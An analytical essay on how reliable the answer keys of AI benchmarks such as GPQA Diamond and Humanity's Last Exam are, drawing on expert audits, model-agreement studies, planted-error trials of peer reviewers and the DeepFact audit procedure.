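GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* described GPQA as "clearly saturated". By 1 September, Vals AI listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%, and had stopped running the test on new models because scores had saturated. GPT-6 Astra later reached 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. A model with that score is marked wrong on about seven of the 198 questions, so it matters whether the model or the answer key is wrong on those seven.

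The most careful expert review came from FindTheFlaws, whose science set consists of adapted Diamond questions. During the set's preparation, 20 specialists checked step-by-step versions of the question writers' solutions. Recchia and colleagues marked 7 of the 198 questions as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question writers. For several of these, one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt. The expert disagreement rate, meaning the share of items whose answer key qualified reviewers dispute after a stated review procedure, is therefore 3.5%.

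That figure could overstate how many answer keys are wrong, since the writer may be right when a specialist disagrees. It could also be too low, because the specialists saw a version of the writer's solution before giving their view, which may have made its errors harder to notice. Experts who solved each question from scratch might find more errors.

Land and Bikel looked for wrong answer keys without asking experts. They used the answers of 114 models to estimate each model's ability, then checked whether stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to match the key on each question. On 6 of the 165 Diamond questions they analysed, the stronger models tended to agree on an answer other than the key's. According to labels assigned by GPT-5.4, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items across the study's seven tests had wrong keys. But only one of those 200 was a Diamond question, so the evidence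 that the keys to the other five are wrong is weaker.

Land and Bikel counted the Diamond key as correct on all six, reasoning that non-experts could not settle such questions. They suggest that weaker models were guessing while stronger ones fell for a plausible wrong option. But the same pattern would appear if the stronger models were right and the key was wrong. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) flagged 140 questions across Diamond and four other tests, for manual review or because models disagreed with the key. They repeated their main comparison without these questions but did not treat the flags as corrections to the key. Agreement among models is therefore a good reason to recheck a question, but not to change its key.

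Other audits report much higher rates. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* summarises an audit of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro but does not name the auditor. The faults included formatting errors, wrong keys and questions with several valid answers. The 12% is the highest rate among the three tests, not the rate for GPQA. Top models scored around 98% on the auditor's cleaned versions. The summary attributes a supposed limit of 92% to 93% on Diamond to the faulty questions, but models have since passed it. The jump to 98% is also hard to interpret, because removing questions that models miss raises their scores whether or not the key was wrong.

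*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), by an independent researcher who used AI models in the checking, claims that at least 26% of Diamond is defective. If that 26% all had wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 74%. The formula for the score can be used to test such claims. To reach 96.3%, a model that answered every sound question correctly would also have to repeat the key's mistake on about 86% of the bad ones.

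| Assumed share of wrong keys | Score ceiling | Share of bad questions on which the model must match the key |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5%, if every question disputed in FindTheFlaws has a wrong key | 96.5% | possibly none |
| 8%, as in the worked example | 92% | at least 54% |
| 12%, the highest rate in the audit of three tests | 88% | at least 69% |
| 26%, the claim in *Humanity's Last Hallucination* | 74% | at least 86% |

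A 26% rate is believable if it covers defects of every kind, including missing details that leave the intended answer clear. It is much less believable as a rate of wrong answer keys, because the best models would have to choose the same wrong option as the writer almost every time on those questions. The evidence best fits a wrong-key rate of a few per cent. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, has provoked much larger disputes over its key.

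### Why checking only the misses flatters a model

An audit of only the questions a model missed also can't reveal answer keys that unfairly gave the model a point, only those that unfairly denied it one.

In the example with an 8% error rate, the second model misses 6.9 questions out of 100. Of these, 3.7 are errors on sound questions and 3.2 are bad questions on which its answer did not match the key. If experts review the misses perfectly, they will remove the 3.2 bad questions, and the model's score will rise from 93.1% to 96.2%. But the 4.8 bad questions on which it gave the same wrong answer as the key stay in the test and are scored as correct, so its true accuracy on the remaining questions is only 91.2%.

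For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined six physics tests other than GPQA. On four of them, they looked only at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had received no credit. For the three tests drawn from public sources, they blamed the test or its scoring software in 148 of 152 cases and the model in four. Some of the scoring errors were obvious, such as giving no credit for an algebraically equivalent formula. The review leaves little doubt that the original scores were far too low, but it provides less evidence about how often the model earned credit for repeating a mistake in the reference answer.

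Reviewing every question avoids this bias but takes more work. Ansari and colleagues reviewed a 50-question test of condensed matter theory written by experts. They kept 20 questions unchanged, repaired 29 and dropped one. Many repairs only supplied a missing assumption or clarified a convention, but they show how often specialists leave out something another specialist needs.

### Scoring above the experts on a test that experts wrote

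The leading models' 95% and the experts' 65% are scores on different sets of questions, so they don't show that models are 30 points better. Artificial Analysis displays the 65% beside its Diamond scores, but that figure comes from the whole unfiltered collection. On Diamond, the original validators matched the key almost by definition, because a question entered the subset only if they had matched it or had made a clear mistake. A fair comparison would need new experts to answer the Diamond questions without seeing the solutions.

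Models would probably beat most individual experts in such a comparison. An expert works in a narrow specialism and has about 15 minutes, while one model answers questions from all three sciences. Validators would also lose points on sound questions because of mistakes and gaps in their knowledge.

A model can outscore experts on an answer key that experts wrote, because the key can be more accurate than any one expert taking the test. The writer of a question can start from a result they know well and build a problem around it, which is easier than solving an unfamiliar problem. Two validators then help filter out the writer's mistakes. A model can therefore show that it surpasses individual experts by matching the key.

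GPQA's answer key cannot show that a model surpasses the people who made the key. If a question's writer and both validators make the same mistake, a model loses a point for answering correctly and gains one for repeating the mistake. Near the ceiling, the score no longer shows whether a model avoids the key's mistakes or repeats them. If the key is wrong on all seven questions that FindTheFlaws disputes, a model that scores 96.3% could be right on 99.8% of the sound questions and repeat none of the mistakes, or be right on 96.2% of them and repeat all seven.

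Small differences between the leading models also mean little because Diamond has only 198 questions. Each is worth half a percentage point, and a score near 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone. Researchers can learn more from the few questions on which strong models disagree with the answer key. Statistical methods can estimate accuracy without trusting the key, but someone has to work out the answer again to decide whether the models or the key are correct on a particular question. The physicists who reviewed CritPt, a test of research-level physics, wrote new solutions because the official ones are not public. Graded against these solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the problems, with the wording unchanged. The model's published score on the full set of 70 was 32.3%, and Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the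 answers were graded.

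## Humanity's Last Exam: experts disputing the answer key

A question could enter GPQA's Diamond subset only if other experts had matched its answer or made a clear mistake. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, when models were close to solving the older tests. A question qualified only if the leading models of the day got it wrong, but no second expert had to solve it. Four groups have since checked parts of the answer key. The share of questions they faulted ranges from 15% to 46%, largely because they counted different things.

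The exam has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. About three-quarters require a short exact answer, such as a number, which an AI judge compares with the answer key. The rest are multiple-choice questions with at least five options.

### How the organisers collected the questions

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' paper in *Nature*, reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Most of these contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

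Contributors first had to try their question on several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. An exact-answer question qualified only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model answered correctly. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of options. Contributors logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 questions.

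Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the surviving questions in their own fields. Each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its contributor improve it. In a second round, organisers and reviewers approved the best questions. These rounds cut the 13,000 questions to 6,000 and then to the final exam. The exam also has a private set of questions for detecting models that have trained on the public set.

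Reviewers were not expected to check a solution if this would take more than five minutes, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the test. The *Nature* version leaves out the time limit but still states that reviewers were not expected to verify each solution in full. GPQA's expert validators, by comparison, had to answer each question themselves. For many questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the key was therefore one person's answer, which a reviewer had found reasonable.

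After the release, the organisers offered rewards for reporting errors and checked each report, consulting the question's author when necessary. They also removed questions that a model could easily answer with a search engine.

### Why questions that models fail gather wrong keys

Suppose a contributor submits an exact-answer question with a wrong key. A model that answers correctly does not match the key, and neither does a model that makes a different mistake. The filter rejects the question only if a model gives the same wrong answer as the contributor. Even a filter that rejects most sound questions will therefore let through nearly all those with wrong keys.

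Nobody knows how many of the submitted questions had wrong keys. If, for example, 3% of the 70,000 attempts did, and all of those stumped the models, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter, or 16%. The filter alone would have made wrong keys more than five times as common.

In general, let *e* be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, *s* the share of those wrong-key questions that stump the models, and *p* the share of all submitted questions that stump the models. The share of wrong keys among the surviving questions is *e* × *s* / *p*. In the illustration this is 0.03 × 1 / 0.186, or 0.16. Better models make *p* smaller, which raises this share. The next table keeps the 2,100 wrong keys and changes only how many of the 67,900 sound questions the models fail.

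| Sound questions that stump the models | Questions that survive | Wrong keys among the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36,050 | 6% |
| 16%, as in the illustration | 13,000 | 16% |
| 5% | 5,495 | 38% |
| 1% | 2,779 | 76% |

A test built today from questions the best models get wrong belongs in a lower row of this table than the exam did in 2024.

The illustration simplifies in several ways. The 70,000 attempts probably include repeated versions of the same question. Models sometimes make the same mistake as the contributor. If they did so on 30% of the questions with wrong keys, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept would fall from 16% to 11%. Human reviewers would also catch some of the errors. On the other hand, a contributor who keeps altering a question until the models fail may stop at a version they have answered wrongly themselves.

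The filter probably also changes which kinds of error survive. If a contributor's mistake is a common misconception, the models may share it and match the wrong key, and the filter then removes the question. The wrong keys that survive should more often be individual slips, which a second expert can catch. But the filter also favours questions whose correct answer contradicts a common misconception, because models get those wrong. A reviewer who holds the misconception will dispute a correct key. A disputed answer may therefore be a contributor's error or a fact that few specialists know.

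### FutureHouse and the organisers

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis. It also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted. Checking answers against the literature is sensible for established chemistry, but a conflict between the answer key and a published paper does not show which is wrong.

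The organisers had run two audits of their own before the release. In each, they recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble, such as those that relied on rounded numbers. The second audit, on a new sample, led to a final estimate of 15.4% for the expert disagreement rate. With a sample of 200, chance alone could move that figure by about five points either way.

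It is debatable whether this rate measured *expert* disagreement. Phan and colleagues call the auditors expert reviewers and report samples of 300 questions each, while the *Nature* version describes students and samples of 200. A student who works through a whole problem may check it better than a professor who spends five minutes on it, but is less likely to know an obscure result that decides the answer.

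After FutureHouse published its figure, the organisers had several reviewers examine a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed.

The organisers argue that the lower figure is the better one. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. This is a good reason to have more than one reviewer, but the only reviewer who knows the decisive paper may instead be the one who objects to the key. Outvoting that reviewer would then keep a wrong answer. Letting question authors reply has a similar drawback, because they know their questions best but also have a stake in them.

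A second defence is that contributors drew on their own experiments, so outsiders may not find the answer in any publication. The filter makes this more plausible, since models are especially likely to fail on things that nobody has written down. But the organisers' abstract describes every answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and reviewers cannot easily verify an answer that rests on one scientist's unpublished experience, even if it is true. A model's score on that question then measures whether it agrees with that scientist.

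The organisers also point out that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that the literature fully supported. This can explain some of the objections, but only 24% of the exam's questions are multiple choice, so it would explain a large share of them only if multiple-choice questions were much more common in biology and chemistry.

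### A recheck of all 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, some on the Qwen team, which develops language models. In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question's statement, answer and worked solution, and several AI models attempted each question up to eight times. Internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence and passed 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs for questions that looked fixable, and internal experts settled the final wording of 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

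A question passed the first stage only if there was positive evidence that it was sound, and many of the revisions corrected only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. The 73% figure therefore does not mean that 73% of the exam is wrong.

The models' scores give a better idea of how many faults mattered. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions, and separately reported scores for questions whose statement or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set and 38.04 points on the changed questions. If the changed questions account for the entire gain, they make up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the full set. The same calculation also gives 26% for Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and two Claude models. The share of wrong keys among the questions that Zhai and colleagues could settle must be lower, because some changes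 corrected only the question's statement. In computer science, for example, 95% of the defects in question statements were errors of notation or formatting.

Models scored between 8% and 20% on the changed questions before the revisions and between 43% and 52% afterwards, gains of about 30 to 40 points. Every model then did at least as well on these questions as on the whole revised exam. The questions had apparently been hard for the models because they were faulty rather than because the subject was difficult, as one would expect if the original filter had selected for faulty questions.

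However, the measurement of the gain is partly circular. Zhai and colleagues used models' failures to help decide which questions to re-examine, and models also proposed some of the repairs. If the experts favoured an answer that several models had given, the scores would rise whether or not that answer was right. Zhai and colleagues tried to limit this by treating agreement among models as a reason for expert review rather than proof. A stricter test would have specialists repair the questions without seeing any model's answer.

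The revisions did not reverse the order of any two of the seven models in the results. Faulty questions can therefore make a score a poor measure of what a model knows but barely affect comparisons between models. Those comparisons are more likely to be affected once models approach the score ceiling.

### A disputed question about acceptance rates

One of the answers that Zhai and colleagues changed concerns speculative decoding, a way to make language models faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a large target model checks them all at once. Suppose that the draft model gave a proposed token *t* the probability *P*draft(*t*) and the target model gave it *P*target(*t*). The program accepts the token with probability

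min(1, *P*target(*t*) / *P*draft(*t*)).

The question asked what acceptance rate to expect in a sanity check that uses the same model as both draft and target. The contributor answered "less than 1", and the reviewers changed the answer to exactly 1.

The reviewers' argument is simple. One model gives a token one probability, so the ratio is 1 and the program accepts every token.

The contributor was thinking of how computers carry out the calculation. A graphics processor uses one routine to produce a single token and another to check several at once. The two routines round numbers differently, so the draft and target models' probabilities for a token can differ slightly. These differences do not cancel out, because the acceptance probability cannot exceed 1. The draft model proposes each token with probability *P*draft(*t*), so the expected acceptance rate is the sum, over all possible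 tokens, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Suppose there are only two tokens, to which the draft model gives 50% each and the target model gives 49.9% and 50.1%. The expected rate is then 0.499 + 0.5 = 0.999.

Zhai and colleagues classified the original key as an incorrect answer because the contributor had treated a quirk of the hardware as a property of the algorithm. They are right if the question is about the algorithm. But engineers run sanity checks on real machines, and an engineer who sees 0.999 needs to know that it may not be a bug. Each answer is correct under its own assumption, so the dispute seems to come more from an assumption the question left out than from a wrong key. Adding "in exact arithmetic" to the question would settle it.

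The case also gives some support to the organisers' appeal to practical experience. Someone who had only read about the algorithm would answer 1, while someone who had run the check might have seen a slightly lower number. A model that reasoned from the formula would also answer 1 and fail to match the key, which would make the question more likely to pass the filter.

### Physicists review 99 questions

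*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that check other models' reasoning. The researchers needed reliable physics questions, so they selected 99 from the exam that had no images, called for an exact answer and required several steps of physical reasoning. On close review, they found 16 whose reference answer was wrong or physically impossible, and reported them to the organisers. That is 16%, though with so few questions the rate for problems of this kind could plausibly be between 10% and 25%. Yeadon had contributed to the exam, so this was not an outside audit.

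Yeadon and colleagues set nine questions aside for a pilot and prepared the other 90 for the main study. They dropped 11 of the 90 because the questions were flawed. Three described an imaginary universe whose rules were too loose to determine an answer. Another relied on Basquin's law, which relates the size of a repeated load to the number of cycles a material survives. Answering it required assuming a maximum number of cycles. The answer key used 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice.

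The physicists judged 11 of the 90 questions unsuitable and corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 they kept, so 25 questions, or 28%, were unusable as written. That is close to FutureHouse's 29%, while counting only the corrected answers would give 16%, close to the organisers' figure for the whole exam. The subjects differ, so the match may be accidental, but the definition of a fault can clearly make a large difference to an audit's result.

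| Audit | Questions checked | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answer conflicts with published research | 29% |
| Organisers | Sample of 200 from the whole exam | Dispute remains after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Dispute remains after several reviews and the author's reply | about 18% |
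| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer dissents | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Statement, answer or worked solution needed revision | 46% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Reviewers could not settle whether it was valid | 28% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 in physics | Answer is wrong or physically impossible | 16% |

The pilot measured how often physicists agree when they judge AI-written solutions. Six annotators independently assessed 18 solutions to six of the questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. They agreed on exactly which step contained the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if adjacent steps counted as a match.

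Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement. When a model tries an approach and then abandons it, annotators may differ on whether a false statement made during the attempt counts as an error in the solution. Yeadon and colleagues wrote a rule for such cases before the main study. Much of the low agreement may therefore have come from an unclear task rather than mistakes about physics. Developers who train a model on experts' judgements of individual steps should still expect those labels to be much less consistent than labels for final answers.

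The 93% agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Yeadon and colleagues had access to the reference answers when they prepared their labels. Annotators who compare a solution with the same wrong reference will agree on the wrong verdict. A test that scores only the final answer would also give full credit to some solutions with flawed reasoning. In the main study, 24 of 237 solutions contained an error but still reached the right answer.

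### Which disputes show that the key is wrong

Some disputes can be settled by calculation. One question in the exam asked for a formula for the dimension of a certain space of differential forms on *n*-dimensional projective space. Zhai and colleagues worked out the cases where *n* is small, and the results did not match the key's formula. The correct formula is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A mathematician who had defended the key's formula could repeat the calculation and would have to abandon that formula.

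On the questions about acceptance rates and Basquin's law, however, the experts start from different assumptions, and each can accept that the other's answer follows from the other's assumption. A larger panel would show which assumption is more popular, but that would not make it the right one. The remedy is to state the intended assumption in the question or drop the question from the exam.

Experts can also keep disagreeing when the question is clear and everyone understands the arguments, because the evidence does not yet settle the answer. This may happen when a biologist's unpublished experiments contradict the published ones. The organisers note that doctors, too, often disagree about complex cases. Until there is new evidence, the answer key for such a question records only one side's view, and a model that gives the other side's answer is not necessarily wrong.

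A count of votes doesn't show whether a disagreement comes from an error, a badly posed question or an open question, so experts usually have to exchange reasons to find out. If one expert concedes after seeing the argument, there was probably an error, although people sometimes concede to a confident colleague who is wrong. If both agree once someone states a missing assumption, the question was badly posed. If they still disagree, the question may be open. The organisers' audits included such discussions, but their published rates do not separate these outcomes.

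Zhai and colleagues' results suggest that the mix varies by subject. Among the questions that did not pass their first stage, reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong, and left fewer than 4% undecided in each. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers undecided. Zhai and colleagues deliberately put questions in the uncertain group when the answer was hard to verify or they lacked the right specialist, so these figures do not show that most of those questions are open. Yeadon's physicists settled most of the questions they examined, so some of the uncertain physics questions probably need only a more suitable reviewer.

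Most of the confirmed mistakes in this exam seem to have been individual experts' errors, since another specialist noticed them. They show that an answer key based on one expert's answer and a short review is unreliable. They provide little evidence about errors that experts share, because experts don't dispute answers they all believe are correct.

The distinction also affects how to read a model's score. If all the disputed answers in the organisers' estimate were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. But a model can earn the point on a badly posed question by guessing which assumption the question's author made, and on an open question by taking the author's side. It could therefore score above 85% without repeating any factual errors.

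## Specialists searching for errors planted in papers and AI reports

When experts dispute an answer key, it is often unclear who is right. Planted errors avoid this problem, and medical journals were already using them to test their reviewers in the 1990s.

### Errors planted in medical manuscripts

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they must sign their reports. Neither changed how many weaknesses the reviewers noticed.

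*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They were best at noticing biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this flaw, but fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context.

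Deliberate omissions can't explain most of the misses, because the reviewers who didn't reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. Some omissions are still likely, since a review isn't meant to list every fault and someone who finds a fatal flaw may not bother to list the others.

Training helps reviewers find only slightly more errors. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of trials up to April 2022, includes one trial that counted errors, in which trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine and untrained reviewers found 2.7. In the *BMJ* trial, the benefit had disappeared six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a nonprofit that works on scientific publishing. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, so they may partly have become harsher rather than more perceptive. A count of planted errors can't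 distinguish between the two because it leaves out objections to things that were correct.

Choosing better reviewers is difficult too. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* reports that academic rank, research training and grant funding do not predict who will review well. Reviewers rarely find out what they missed, so they lack the rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition.

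These results are compatible with both random oversights and ones that reviewers share. The *BMJ* reviewers found about 29% of the major errors in the first paper. If every error were equally easy to notice and reviewers worked independently, three of them would together find about 64%. But some errors were much easier to notice than others. If reviewers notice a certain kind of error only 5% of the time, three reviewers have a 14% chance of catching it, and a journal would need 45 for a 90% chance, which in practice makes that kind of error a blind spot. Neither trial included non-experts, so the results do not show whether medical training causes such blind spots or fails to remove them.

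### Forty-five scientists on what counts as a valid criticism

Reviewers also raise objections that don't concern planted errors, and someone has to judge whether these are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. They rated the significance of those that were, then assessed the evidence for those that were at least marginally significant.

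For 27 papers, two scientists independently rated the same 908 criticisms. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct and 88.0% of the time on whether its evidence was sufficient, but only 59.9% of the time on its significance.

The agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks because both scientists accepted most criticisms. They would have agreed about 80% of the time even if each had rejected the same number of criticisms at random. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings and was 0.82.

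The two scientists agreed on 86% of the criticisms but mostly disagreed about which ones were incorrect, which is why the two measures seem to conflict. If both scientists rejected criticisms at the same rate, each rejected about 11% of them. When one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. This rate was about 20% for criticisms by human reviewers and just over half for those by AI systems.

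Some of this disagreement probably comes from different standards rather than different beliefs about the science. The scientists had instructions to mark a criticism as incorrect if they had even slight doubt about any part of it, but no practice session to settle what that meant. Even so, if a developer used one scientist's rejection as a label, a second scientist would often disagree with it.

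On average, 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's top-rated human reviewer were correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AI systems. But 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct and also highly significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the top-rated human's.

A typical human reviewer raised only about 26% of the criticisms that another reviewer of the same paper did. This is encouraging for panels, because reviewers who notice different problems can make up for one another's omissions. But two reviewers may also notice the same problems and choose to raise different ones, and we can't tell from low overlap whether there were flaws that every reviewer missed.

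### Claims hidden in AI research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used planted errors to test how well specialists check deep research reports, which are long documents that an AI system writes after searching the web. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check.

The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they assessed. Huang and colleagues chose students over professors because senior researchers in a pilot had often been less attuned to fine details. Each specialist wrote six research questions in their own field for three AI systems to answer, then chose one report from each system, picking those they felt most confident about checking. The main test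 set has 15 reports, which implies that only five specialists took part.

For each report, the specialist judged about 40 claims, which Huang and colleagues had selected for their importance and risk of being wrong. The specialist could label each claim as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. Huang and colleagues also mixed in hidden test claims whose status they already knew.

Huang and colleagues made the false claims by changing genuine sentences from the reports. One original sentence credited one paper with a finding about mobile antibiotic resistance genes and a second paper with a finding about less mobile ones, and the altered version swapped the two papers. Another edit changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the primary factor. For the true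 claims, they chose narrow statements with an explicit citation, such as a particular statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the source supported each statement.

The specialists knew that the material contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They reported high confidence but judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. When Huang and colleagues later revealed how they had made the hidden claims, the specialists accepted 99.3% of the intended labels, so faulty labels can't explain the low score.

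### Why rejecting everything would have scored higher

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false and 23 were true. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 83.9%, far above the specialists.

Accuracy here seems to be the share of hidden claims judged correctly, with no adjustment for the surplus of false ones. All four accuracy figures that Huang and colleagues report, for the first round and the three later audits, match a whole number of claims out of 143. They do not report accuracy separately for true and false claims, but the totals limit how the mistakes could have been divided. In the first round, the specialists misjudged 56 claims. They could have rejected at most 23 true claims, so they must have accepted at least 33 false ones. The same reasoning applies to later rounds if "inconclusive" counts as a rejection, as it does when Huang and colleagues score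 AI checkers.

| Round | Hidden claims judged correctly | Accuracy | False claims accepted, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 87 | 60.8% | 33 to 56 |
| After the first audit | 115 | 80.4% | 5 to 28 |
| After the second audit | 122 | 85.3% | 0 to 21 |
| After the third audit | 130 | 90.9% | 0 to 13 |
| Rejecting every claim | 120 | 83.9% | 0 |

Working alone, the specialists therefore accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors. The actual rate is probably near the top of that range, because the true claims were easy to confirm. After the third audit, the rate was at most 11%. The audits clearly reduced false acceptance, although it took two audits for accuracy to exceed what rejecting every claim would have scored.

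The 60.8% is the specialists' score on the hidden claims, and it doesn't estimate how often they misjudge ordinary ones. According to the final labels, only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported. A specialist who accepted every true claim and 47% of false ones would score about 61% on the hidden claims but 87% on the ordinary ones. About 15% of the ordinary claims they approved would still be false.

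### How the audit works

Huang and colleagues let AI agents challenge the answer key in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An agent checks every claim, and when its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its verdict with reasons and evidence. An auditor compares this case with the reasons for the existing label and changes the label if the agent's evidence is stronger. The researchers then score the agent against the revised key.

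In this study three agents challenged the specialists' labels, and the specialists audited the challenges. The first agent was a general-purpose one built on GPT-4.1. The second, also built on GPT-4.1, was DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues designed to search widely and then question each source in detail. The third was DeepFact-Eval with the stronger GPT-5. The specialists did not know how good each agent was, and they were warned that both the agents and their own earlier verdicts could be wrong.

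A dispute about breast cancer shows how such a challenge proceeds. It arose when Huang and colleagues, in a separate exercise, used DeepFact-Eval to recheck SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims.

1. SciFact labelled as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer". Its evidence was a Swedish study of 1,577 women with breast cancer and 1,513 without, which found no convincing link between the disease and any common version of the gene.
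2. DeepFact-Eval challenged the label and called the claim false.
3. As evidence, the agent pointed out that clinical geneticists regard CHEK2 as a gene that moderately raises the risk of breast cancer, because of harmful variants such as one called 1100delC.
4. The human reviewer ruled that the Swedish study supported only a narrower claim about common versions of the gene. The study had even found 1100delC in 0.7% of patients and 0.4% of other women, though this difference could have been due to chance.
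5. The reviewer changed the label to false.

To reach this ruling, the reviewer mainly had to compare the claim's wording with two pieces of evidence already presented. This is much easier than searching the literature without knowing what might be wrong, and it probably explains much of the procedure's success.

The agent disagreed with SciFact on 29 of 188 claims. In 12 cases, including this one, SciFact's own evidence did not support its label. For the other 17, experts compared the reasons for each side without knowing which came from the agent. They favoured SciFact in six cases and the agent in four, and could not decide on the other seven.

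### Better judges or better evidence?

Accuracy on the hidden claims rose with each audit, but the agents also became stronger, so the specialists may simply have followed better advice. For the first audit, Huang and colleagues report how each specialist's verdict changed after seeing the agent's. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Specialist's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Specialist right after the audit | Specialist wrong after the audit |
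|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The specialists did more than follow the agent. They reached 80.4% accuracy, whereas copying the agent, which was right on 104 claims, would have given 72.7%. Of the 63 claims on which exactly one side was right, the specialists judged 51 correctly. They accepted 80% of the agent's good corrections and rejected 83% of its bad ones.

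The last row shows the procedure's main weakness: an audit triggered by disagreement can't correct an error both sides share. Where the specialist and the agent made the same mistake, nobody challenged the label, so the labels on all 16 claims stayed wrong. A stronger agent can later challenge some of these labels, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

There is no similar breakdown for the second and third audits. Huang and colleagues also had the three agents audit one another, and found that a weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as the reverse. They conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. If this is also true of people, the specialists probably improved in later rounds mostly because the agents found more evidence for them to consider.

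The specialists also saw the same claims several times, which may account for some of the gain. A control group that rechecked its verdicts without an agent would have shown how much. Researchers could test whether the specialists had become better judges by giving them new reports to check alone.

The audits took less time than the original labelling. Together they took 34.5% of the specialists' time, and the third took less than 6%. But with only five specialists, the exact figures could easily differ for another group. Huang and colleagues tested their results by resampling the 15 reports, which does not fully address this problem because each specialist checked three of them.

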